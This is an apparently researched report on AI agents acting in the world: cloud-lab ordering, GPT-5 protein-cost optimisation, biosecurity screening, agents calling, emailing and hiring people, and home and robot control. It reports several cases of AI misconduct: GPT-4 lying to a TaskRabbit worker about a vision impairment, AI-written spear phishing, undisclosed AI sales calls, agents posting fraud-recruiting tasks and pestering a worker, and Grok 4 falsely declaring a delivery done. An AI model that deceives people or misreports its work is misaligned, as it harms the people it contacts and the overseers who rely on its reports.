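Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, publishes ordering instructions written for AI agents. According to Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents*, an agent first requests the list of services, with their prices and required inputs, and then submits an order. An order to find out whether Ginkgo can make a certain fluorescent protein might look like this:

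```json
{
  "service_slug": "cell-free-protein-expression-validation",
  "customer_email": "orders@example.org",
  "protein_count": 1,
  "replicate_count": 3,
  "proteins": [
    {
      "name": "Green_1",
      "target_sequence": "MSKGEELFTG..."
    }
  ]
}
```

The letters in the last field stand for amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. Ginkgo's system returns a link to a checkout page, so the agent also needs a way to pay, such as a card token with a spending limit. The test costs $39 per sample. Within ten days, the customer learns whether the protein was produced and receives images of the result.

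An order for an automated experiment typically goes through five steps:

1. The customer, or an agent, puts the design into a structured format that states what goes into each sample.
2. Software checks that the laboratory has the materials and that its instruments can run the design.
3. More software translates the design into instructions for each machine, such as a pipetting robot or an incubator.
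4. The robots run the experiment, while staff prepare chemicals and load supplies.
5. The laboratory returns the measurements, which an agent can use to design the next experiment.

In 2023, Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 searched the web, read instrument manuals and wrote code for laboratory robots. It planned and ran two well-known types of chemical reaction, although people still carried the plates between instruments.

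### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

OpenAI and Ginkgo published a much larger experiment in February 2026. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins outside living cells. The laboratory breaks open bacteria and mixes the extract with DNA that encodes the protein, along with amino acids, salts and energy sources. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

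GPT-5 had to minimise the cost per gram of sfGFP, a protein that glows green and is therefore easy to measure. It designed experiments for plates with 384 wells, each holding a 20-microlitre reaction. Each plate could hold 78 recipes, with four copies of each, plus controls. Ginkgo's robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received a file of the protein yields.

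This loop ran for six rounds, which the researchers numbered from 0 to 5:

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked from its training alone |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | It had the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff added ingredients that it had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | It gained internet access, a computer, data analysis software, a paper with the best recipe so far, and more detailed measurements |
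| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric written by experts guided the choice of designs |

These rounds add up to 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the better-known totals of more than 36,000 reactions and 580 plates, which cover everything the team ran. The whole project took six months, including two months for the last three rounds.

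GPT-5 had to submit each plate design in a fixed format, and a program rejected any design that broke the rules on layout, controls, number of copies, ingredients in stock or volumes that the robots could dispense. So many designs failed that the team generated twice as many as it needed.

Two flawed plates passed the program's checks. In one, GPT-5 reduced the required amount of a basic buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with too much liquid. The team added a rule against this. In the other, a mistake in converting nanolitres to microlitres left only glucose and ribose in every well, and no protein formed. Smith and colleagues conclude that hallucinations were rare, affecting under 1% of the plates. But that figure is for GPT-5 and the checks combined, and GPT-5 alone made more mistakes, because the figure leaves out every design the program had already rejected.

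Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot instructions, and GPT-5 only filled in the recipes. Staff also grew the bacteria, prepared the extract, mixed the stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In round 0, copies of the same recipe often gave very different yields, which GPT-5 flagged in its notes. Staff tested the solutions by hand, diluted some so the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. Typical variation within a plate then fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates.

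The cheapest recipe made sfGFP for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues reported in 2025. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

Both percentages come from tests in small tubes, which staff filled by hand using the best recipes from the robots' plates. Tubes let in more oxygen than the 384-well plates, where the same recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre. Smith and colleagues also took the $698 figure from Olsen's paper instead of running the older recipe alongside their own, so differences between the two laboratories may account for part of the gap.

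Only part of the lower cost seems to be due to GPT-5. At $698 per gram and 2.39 grams per litre, Olsen's mixture cost about $1,676 per litre, while the new one cost about $1,283. Most of that saving must come from using less bacterial extract and DNA, which made up over 90% of the old cost. Ginkgo's standard procedure put the same amounts of both into every well, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. GPT-5 found cheaper combinations of the other ingredients that produced more protein even with less extract and DNA.

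It is also hard to tell how much GPT-5's reasoning mattered. Costs and yields improved sharply in round 3, when GPT-5 gained its new tools and Olsen's recipe, but Ginkgo had just improved the DNA and the extract as well. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional optimisation program given the same number of plates, although researchers had applied machine learning to this problem before.

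A recipe tuned for sfGFP may suit other proteins badly. The team tried one of its best recipes on twelve other proteins. Six reached a level visible in a standard laboratory test, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that experienced operators were still needed. The work is good evidence that a model can run a long search within limits set by specialists, but weaker evidence that the cheaper recipe will be useful elsewhere.

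### Letting agents write the instructions

AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, gives agents more of the work. 江 (2026) explains in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that the team describes each instrument to the model as a service, with a plain-language account of what it does and how to call it. MCP presents tools in a similar way. Several agents then share the job of searching the literature, choosing chemicals, designing the procedure, writing the instrument code and interpreting the results.

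In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back correctly, which took 11,382 hardware operations. If each operation worked 99.99% of the time and any failure ruined the run, only about one run in three would succeed. A system like this therefore needs either extremely reliable machines or a way to recover from faults. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people had to help with a few equipment failures. People also built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells or animals.

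Other groups have connected models to laboratories this year:

- The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AutoLabs to shorten the surprisingly slow job of setting up a robot. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), it translates a scientist's goal into the robot's own language.
- Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, combine writing a procedure and running it in one system.
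- In October, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reported that agents linked to laboratory robots had found proteins that bind very tightly to cancer targets.

Remote laboratories do not remove the difficulties of physical work. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences*, an August 2026 preprint, lists silent failures, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous instructions. An agent whose samples are in the wrong order gets a normal-looking data file and may base the next round of experiments on it, whereas deploying broken software usually produces an error message. When somebody does notice a fault, graduate students fix it, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests.

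### Written knowledge and manual skill

A beginner may read in a protocol that a liquid should be added slowly to avoid disturbing the cells. Someone who has done this many times knows how slowly to add it and can see when the cells look unhealthy. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, and a model that answers written questions better than most experts may still be unable to pass it on.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models can help novices perform biology tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block some biology questions. The other 76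 had only the internet.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

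| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a small disadvantage and a large benefit.

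The participants' chats help explain the pattern. People easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when they had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, presumably because videos can show movements that text can only describe.

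Some of the written advice was also wrong, so lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, which limits what a trial with mid-2025 models can show about current ones. Earlier hands-on studies add little evidence because they had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

A remote laboratory would have solved some of these people's problems, because a robot can pipette accurately for a customer who has never used a pipette. But if the order contains the wrong DNA sequence, the robot will still build it.

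For a standard service, the operator's skill replaces the customer's. Ginkgo's specialists have worked out how to run the $39 protein test, so a novice who submits a correct sequence should get the same result as a professor. For a new experiment, someone still has to work out why the solutions clog the dispenser or why identical samples give different results. In the GPT-5 study, Ginkgo's staff did this. Each time they turn a fix into a routine procedure, the next customer needs less skill. How much a complete novice could achieve with an agent and a remote laboratory is unknown, because Hong and colleagues' participants had no robots and, as Turner points out, the AutoDNA team did not test novices.

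### What is on the menu

Ginkgo Cloud Lab lists 14 services, nearly all of which involve making or measuring proteins. These are some of the prices:

| Service | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Grow a picture in fluorescent bacteria | $25 per plate | Up to 7 days |
| Test whether a protein forms in a cell-free mixture | $39 per sample | Up to 10 days |
| Make, purify and measure a protein | $159 per sample | Up to 12 days |
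| Try 24 conditions to find the best one for a protein | $199 per sample | Up to 11 days |
| Set up a test of what binds to a new target | $1,399 per target | Up to 4 weeks |

An agent with a modest budget can afford most of these experiments. The wait for results may limit it more than the price, because an agent that needs the result of each protein test before it designs the next could take 100 days to complete ten rounds.

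Customers can also propose experiments not on the list. Barchart's *Ginkgo Bioworks Launches Ginkgo Cloud Lab Powered by Autonomous Lab Infrastructure* describes EstiMate, an agent that reads a protocol written in ordinary language and immediately estimates whether Ginkgo's more than 70 instruments can run it and how much it would cost.

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the month of Ginkgo's launch, argues that only a handful of companies offer such laboratories to outside customers. One of them, Emerald Cloud Lab, reportedly charges at least $250,000 a year. Each company has its own software for describing experiments, and adapting a protocol to it involves long consultations with the company's engineers. That effort is worthwhile for testing thousands of samples, but rarely for running an unusual experiment once.

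Researchers counted 15 cloud laboratories worldwide in an April 2025 paper summarised in RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management*. According to a forum post, most of the 15 are companies' internal facilities, which a start-up or an individual scientist could not use.

A scientist can also buy a pipetting robot for about $16,000 and have a coding agent control it. This avoids the provider's prices and contracts, but the scientist has to supply the practical skill and repair the robot.

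Public funding will probably widen access to remote laboratories in the US. The National Science Foundation is giving 20 teams a total of $380 million over four years to build a national network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely. It had originally announced up to $100 million. The Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation, is adding about $20 million. The laboratories will cover chemistry, metals and electronics as well as biology, and will run workflows that users write, so agents will be able to do much more than order from a fixed menu of protein tests.

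### Checking customers and orders

Brockmann and colleagues, who study arms control, warn that a government or group with a chemical or biological weapons programme could use a cloud laboratory to make up for missing equipment or hide its work. They expect the laboratory to help with only certain steps in most cases, but they consider current screening too limited to deter a determined customer who can conceal their identity and purpose.

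The forum post argues that there is less reason to worry, because providers question customers about their plans during those long consultations and the work of greatest concern is usually too specialised for a robotic laboratory. It argues that contract research companies, where people do the experiments, pose more risk. Its case is persuasive for custom projects but less so for self-service orders, which need no conversation, although the services that Ginkgo sells this way are narrow. Ginkgo's order format requires no customer details except an email address, so any identity check has to happen elsewhere, such as at payment or before the work begins.

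Suppliers of synthetic DNA have dealt with a similar problem for longer. They can check whether a sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these practices in the US to a series of reactions by government and industry after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* says that wider access to synthetic DNA may add to the risks when it coincides with advances in AI.

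Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that many suppliers still have no explicit duty to screen orders, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* reports that screening is also largely voluntary in the European Economic Area. A customer refused by one supplier may therefore find another with less strict screening.

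Cloud laboratories cannot rely only on their DNA suppliers' checks. When a laboratory buys DNA for a customer's experiment, the supplier is selling to the laboratory, and only the laboratory can find out who wants the work done and why. The forum post recommends that laboratories screen the experimental procedure as well as the sequences, and that governments set common rules so that a customer refused by one provider cannot just switch to another.

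The 43 participants in the Australia Group coordinate export controls on materials and equipment that could be used for chemical or biological weapons, and maintain common lists of what needs a licence. These lists are easiest to apply to a machine that crosses a border. They are harder to apply to a cloud laboratory, where the machine stays in place while a customer abroad sends instructions and receives data. Brockmann and colleagues write that it is often unclear how the rules for transferring technology and software apply to such services, and that start-ups may not know they have any obligations.

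The automatic checks in the GPT-5 and AutoDNA systems do not fill these gaps. Ginkgo's format rejects volumes that the robots cannot dispense, and AutoDNA simulates an instrument's code before running it, but a harmful experiment could pass both checks. In a commentary on AutoDNA that Turner quotes, James Zou also distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity and calls for screening before an experiment starts.

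The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objects that people using AutoDNA cannot keep track of what it is doing. Haibo Chen, one of its creators, agrees that such a laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, with steps that a person must authorise and a way to pause experiments. Turner would add records of who authorised each experiment and tests of whether the complete system's screening stops agents that try to order prohibited work.

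## Contacting people and hiring them

Cloud laboratories employ people to prepare solutions and clear faults that robots cannot handle. An agent can also contact people directly by writing to them or calling them, or it can pay them to do a job. Each takes only a few API calls, but the outcome depends on what the person decides to do.

### Email and text messages

To send an email, an agent needs an email account and the recipient's address. If the user connects a personal mailbox, the agent's messages go out under the user's name. A developer can instead give the agent its own mailbox through a service such as AgentMail. The agent finds the recipient's address in the user's contacts, on a website or in a commercial database, then calls a tool with the address, a subject line and the text.

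When an agent sends an email, the tool's result usually confirms only that the mail service has accepted the message. The recipient's provider may still put it in the spam folder without telling the sender. A reply may come days later, after the agent's loop has stopped. The mail service then notifies the developer's program, which runs the model again on the whole exchange. Strangers write these replies, so any of them may contain a prompt injection.

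To send text messages, the agent also needs a phone number, which companies such as Twilio rent out through an API. In 2025, Amazon charged 10 cents to send a thousand emails, and Twilio charged about 0.8 cents per text in the US, plus the mobile networks' fees.

Some companies now sell communication services specifically for agents. One is AgentPhone, which is in Stripe's catalogue. Another is Linq, one of four startups that together raised $515 million this year to build internet services for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026).

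### Holding a telephone call

Suppose a user wants a room at a small hotel that takes bookings only by telephone. The agent's program asks a telephone company's API to dial the hotel's number and pass on the sound of the call. Each exchange then has four stages:

1. Software detects that the receptionist has stopped speaking.
2. A speech recognition model turns the sound into text.
3. The language model produces a reply, or first calls a tool, for example to check the user's calendar.
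4. A speech synthesis model turns the reply into sound, which the program plays into the call.

Some newer models take in and produce sound directly. This saves time and preserves tone of voice, but the developer's program has less chance to check the words before the receptionist hears them.

In ordinary conversation, people leave about a fifth of a second between turns. If the agent waits half a second to be sure that the receptionist has finished, then takes 0.2 seconds to recognise the speech, 0.5 to produce the first words of a reply and 0.2 to start speaking them, the receptionist hears nothing for 1.4 seconds and may say "Hello?" into the silence. If the agent waits less time, it interrupts whenever the receptionist pauses to look up a date.

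The program must also correct its record of the call after an interruption. Suppose the model's reply is "Two nights from Friday, and we'll need a cot", and the receptionist breaks in after "Friday". Unless the program deletes the words it never played, the model's input will include a request for a cot that the receptionist never heard.

Vapi, which runs this process for developers, charged 5 cents a minute in 2025, and Twilio charged 1.4 cents a minute for the phone line. A three-minute call therefore cost about 19 cents, plus the cost of the models.

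### What a person adds

A telephone tool only conveys words, but an agent can use it to ask people to do things it cannot do itself. This can lead to almost anything the listener is able to do, since the listener may have the tools, credentials and skills that the agent lacks. If a hotel has no booking API, its receptionist can write a name in the diary. A clerk can look up a paper file, a locksmith can open a door, and an employee with the right password can change a company's records.

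People can also refuse, ask who is calling or check the story with a colleague. How much an agent can achieve this way depends on how often people do what it asks, which varies widely across field experiments.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to highly structured sales calls from software or from staff. Software that did not disclose it was a machine sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Disclosing this at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%.

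Choi, Huang and colleagues found in *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025) that AI callers were substantially less effective than people at getting late borrowers to pay. Handing the calls to people after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people.

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel describe an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. An AI voice agent conducted some of the interviews, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans, and 78% of the applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI.

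Written deception by AI can also work well. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on 101 participants. Emails that AI researched and wrote on its own got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails. The sample was small, and clicking a link doesn't mean that someone would also give away a password.

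### Hiring someone through an API

Amazon's Mechanical Turk has let programmers hire people for small online tasks through an API since 2005. When researchers tested GPT-4 in 2023, they had it ask a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is a marketplace designed for AI agents to hire people. Its makers built it in a day and a half with AI coding tools, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* says an agent can search for people, post tasks, message applicants, book workers and pay into escrow, an account that holds the money until the customer approves the work. It can pay by card or stablecoin.

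Suppose a bakery chain's agent needs to know whether a builder has put up a new shop sign. In the format of a smaller service, described in HumanPing's *REST API Reference*, the request might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Photograph the front of the bakery at 9 Mill Street, with the sign in view",
  "budget_cents": 1500,
  "type": "verification",
  "proof_required": "photo",
  "deadline": "2026-12-08T17:00:00Z"
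}
```

Posting the task locks $15 in escrow. On RentAHuman, people near the shop apply, and the customer or the agent picks one of them. That person takes the photograph at the shop and uploads it. The customer then compares it with the request and releases the money. A similar service for hiring people in Russia, listed in the tool directory Glama, adds a 20% fee, which would bring the cost to $18.

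Checking proof that a worker did the task may be the hardest step to automate, because a photograph could be a week old or AI-generated. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, nearly all on RentAHuman, and found that 37% required a photograph, 27% a video and 31% proof of the worker's identity. Workers therefore give up some privacy for a job that may pay a few dollars. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists authenticating workers' evidence without invasive surveillance as an open problem.

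Workers also risk doing the job without being paid. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, report that one of them applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, then followed the page and sent a screenshot. The customer never accepted the application or paid.

### How many jobs people finish

RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports 776,000 sign-ups by July, so most of the growth came early. These numbers measure how many people signed up to offer work and are poor evidence of how much work anyone bought.

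On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 public listings. Customers had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those had no record of a worker filling a place. Another 39 had a worker assigned, and nine were partly filled.

Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a software vendor's summary of an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, gives an even lower count. A researcher found RentAHuman's internal data unprotected in February, and every profile showed zero bookings. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. But RentAHuman's API handles direct bookings separately from posted tasks, so some people may still have earned money from posted tasks.

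WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for AI agents at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent, Adi, offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic. When Rogers hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours and then an email. An agent can follow up indefinitely at almost no cost unless its developer sets a limit.

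Some people seem to have completed jobs since then. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that holding up signs in public became the usual work within weeks, and that one man at Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing held a sign about being hired by an AI. The company says in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* that it has also handled in-store photographs, recordings of household chores for training robots, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

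Its founder also reports $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch. Most of it may have come from workers, who could pay $10 a month for verification. About 2,000 subscriptions would account for the full amount, even if no jobs had been completed.

YeckehZaare's larger sample, from 31 May, contained 981 listings, of which customers had cancelled 531. YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other posts that weren't tasks, which left 779 listings. Only 72 of these were labelled as having an agent or bot as the customer, and they came from 20 display names. Physical work made up 75% of agents' listings and 45% of people's, but YeckehZaare treats such differences as hypotheses because there were so few customers. Two rival markets had a total of one listing.

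The labels are unreliable. In February, 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through the API or MCP, yet RentAHuman labelled all of them as coming from people or from vaguer categories such as "other". A person with a script could have sent some of the 99, and an agent using a browser could have posted some of the rest. RentAHuman has not published a conclusive count of completed jobs. The public evidence supports only a small number, though private data-collection contracts could add more.

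### Listings that recruit for fraud

Even a small market can cause harm if a customer with harmful aims finds a willing worker. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings for opening Gmail accounts in bulk at $12 to $15 each, and one for impersonating a software engineer in job interviews at $60 an hour. The median price across all listings was $25.

One automated system posted seven listings that told workers to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address, where software collected them. A librarian who took the call would have heard a human voice and had no reason to suspect that software had commissioned it.

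Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers counted one of those as a false alarm. Their six categories of abuse contain only about 35 listings, though, so they seem to have used a broader definition of abuse when counting false alarms. Such rules work as long as fraudsters describe their aims openly, but they would miss a customer who splits a job among several workers so that each part looks innocent.

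Workers may also struggle to find out who is responsible for an unlawful task or an unpaid bill. JURIST's commentary argues that the law isn't ready for this kind of hiring. An agent cannot be sued, so a worker has to identify the person or company that deployed it, but the listing may give only a display name.

### Rules for callers and senders

Most restrictions on these channels were first introduced to fight spam. In the US, a business that uses software to send texts from an ordinary ten-digit number has to register its identity and the purpose of its messages, and mobile networks block unregistered traffic. An agent can rent a number in seconds but may have to wait days to send texts from it.

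US telephone companies also use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's phone company signs a statement of how confident it is that the caller has the right to use the number. This makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but it does not show whether the voice is a machine's or whether the caller is honest.

Since 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users about 5,000 or more messages a day to authenticate their domain and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. An agent that sends fifty emails a day is far below the 5,000-message threshold. It can also word each email differently, which removes a clue that filters use to detect bulk mail.

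In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts robocalls. The ruling came weeks after voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Callers generally need prior consent to call a mobile phone with an AI voice, and that consent must be in writing for marketing calls. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

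These rules still allow AI calls. The agent in the earlier example could generally call the hotel's business landline without prior consent, but it would need consent to call a plumber's mobile phone. The plumber may have given that consent by advertising the number, depending on how a court reads the Act.

Several decisions have since made the position less certain:

- In August 2024, the FCC proposed that callers disclose their use of AI at the start of a call.
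- In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down a separate FCC rule that would have tightened consent for marketing calls.
- In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act.

A judge could therefore reject the 2024 ruling, though it would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice is not artificial. The EU has gone further on disclosure. Since August 2026, its AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Luo and colleagues' results suggest why a sales company might resist such a rule.

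### A standard for agents that deal with companies

A personal agent that contacts a large company may reach another AI agent. On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents, announced a common standard for these exchanges called the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are also helping to develop it, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

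In Personal Agent Protocol, a participating company publishes a file called poppy.json at a fixed address on its website. In one example, a user wants to return a jacket that isn't warm enough. The user's agent reads the shop's file, finds the shop's agent and asks about a return. When the shop needs to see the order, the user signs in on the shop's page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both. Each side declares whether a person or an AI is speaking, but the declaration doesn't prove it.

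The Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) is meant to give companies an alternative to either blocking agents or letting them log in with all of the user's powers. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, notes that the first draft, published on 9 October, offers just two levels of access, read-only and write, with finer limits planned for later. An agent with permission to return one jacket might therefore be able to cancel a different order too, if the company lets agents make such changes.

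The Personal Agent Protocol leaves payments to extensions. Dina (2026) points out in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify also support a rival protocol run by Visa. Companies have to set up the file and a sign-in system before agents can use the protocol, so a small hotel that keeps its bookings on paper will probably continue to get telephone calls.

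## Controlling homes, robots and industrial equipment

A receptionist can question an agent's odd request, but a motor or valve carries out any command that its control software accepts. An agent that operates machines can therefore do whatever that software fails to block.

### Slow goals and fast corrections

Agents can operate machines through tool calls, but language models are too slow to steer most machines directly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes a command about every 12 milliseconds. Current models, even without extended reasoning, produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so a robot that stumbled would fall before the next command arrived.

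Engineers divide the work between the model and a conventional controller. The model sets a goal, such as a place to reach or a temperature to hold, and the controller carries it out by repeatedly measuring the machine's state and correcting it. Thermostats and drones had such controllers long before language models could call tools.

Suppose a farmer in East Yorkshire asks an agent to photograph a barn roof with a drone. The model might output this call:

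```json
{
  "name": "fly_to",
  "arguments": {
    "latitude": 53.8400,
    "longitude": -0.3600,
    "altitude_m": 40
  }
}
```

1. The agent's program sends the position to the flight controller, a small computer on the drone.
2. The flight controller compares the position with its own satellite fix and works out a direction and speed.
3. Hundreds of times a second, it reads its motion sensors and adjusts each rotor to stay on course.
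4. When the drone arrives, it hovers and reports its position. The program adds the report to the model's input, and the model can call the camera tool.

At 10 metres a second, the drone covers 25 to 50 metres in the time the model takes to produce one command, so the model could not steer it around a tree. The flight controller handles some errors well and others not at all:

| What goes wrong | What the flight controller does |
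|---|---|
| A gust pushes the drone sideways | Corrects the course almost at once |
| The battery runs low | Lands or returns to the starting point |
| The model outputs 400 metres instead of 40 | Stops the climb, if the owner has set a maximum height |
| The model leaves out the minus sign, which moves the barn 47 km east into the North Sea | Stops the flight, if the owner has set a boundary |
| The model picks the neighbour's barn, 80 metres away | Flies there |

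The flight controller can check whether a position is inside a boundary, but it has no information about which barn the farmer meant. Similarly, a payment token with a spending limit doesn't prevent an agent from ordering the wrong shoes if their price is within the limit.

### Homes

Home Assistant is open-source software that runs on a computer in the house and controls lights, locks, heating and other devices from many manufacturers. Its built-in voice assistant handles a fixed list of commands. According to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), users can also connect a language model, which can answer open-ended questions, such as what the house's sensors are detecting.

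A home control system can match "Turn off the kitchen light" to a fixed list of commands, but if a user says "I'm away until Sunday, so don't waste heating", it has to work out which settings to change. A model might set every room to 12 degrees until Sunday afternoon, and the thermostats would then run the boiler for days without further output from the model. A thermostat would normally reject a setting of 120 degrees as out of range, but it would hold the house at 12 even if the user's elderly father were staying there.

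Home Assistant also offers an MCP server, through which an app such as Claude or ChatGPT can control devices in the house. Home Assistant's documentation describes two built-in sets of tools. One controls only the devices that the owner has chosen to expose, so an owner can let the app adjust the heating without giving it access to the front door lock. The other can read every device, log and history, and perform any action in the system.

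By default, the server's main address offers both sets of tools, plus any that other add-ons bring later. It requires an administrator's login. An owner can make this address read-only, but each set also has its own address where that setting doesn't apply, so an app connected there can still change things. Claude asks the user before it calls a tool unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool.

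### A robot that delivers butter

Many robots run the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. One program might read a laser scanner while another builds a map and a third drives the wheels. A connector, such as an MCP server, translates a model's tool calls into these messages and returns the results.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used this division to test how well models direct a household robot. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in practical jobs, ran the test on a small wheeled robot with a tray but no arms. The model could call a tool to send the robot to a position on the map, and the robot's ROS software planned the path and avoided obstacles. Other tools turned the robot, took photographs and sent messages to people in the office.

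Six models each attempted every task five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the bag most likely to contain butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
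| Plan a long route in stages of up to 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |
| Average over all six tasks | 40% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 95% |

With five attempts, 40% is only two successes, so small differences between models mean little. Sharrock and colleagues also attribute the 60% for route planning to luck. The models kept choosing points straight towards the target, regardless of walls, and the failed attempts sometimes moved the robot around the corner by accident.

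Many of the failures came from the model's decisions rather than the robot's motors. In one run, the navigation software worked, but Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up.

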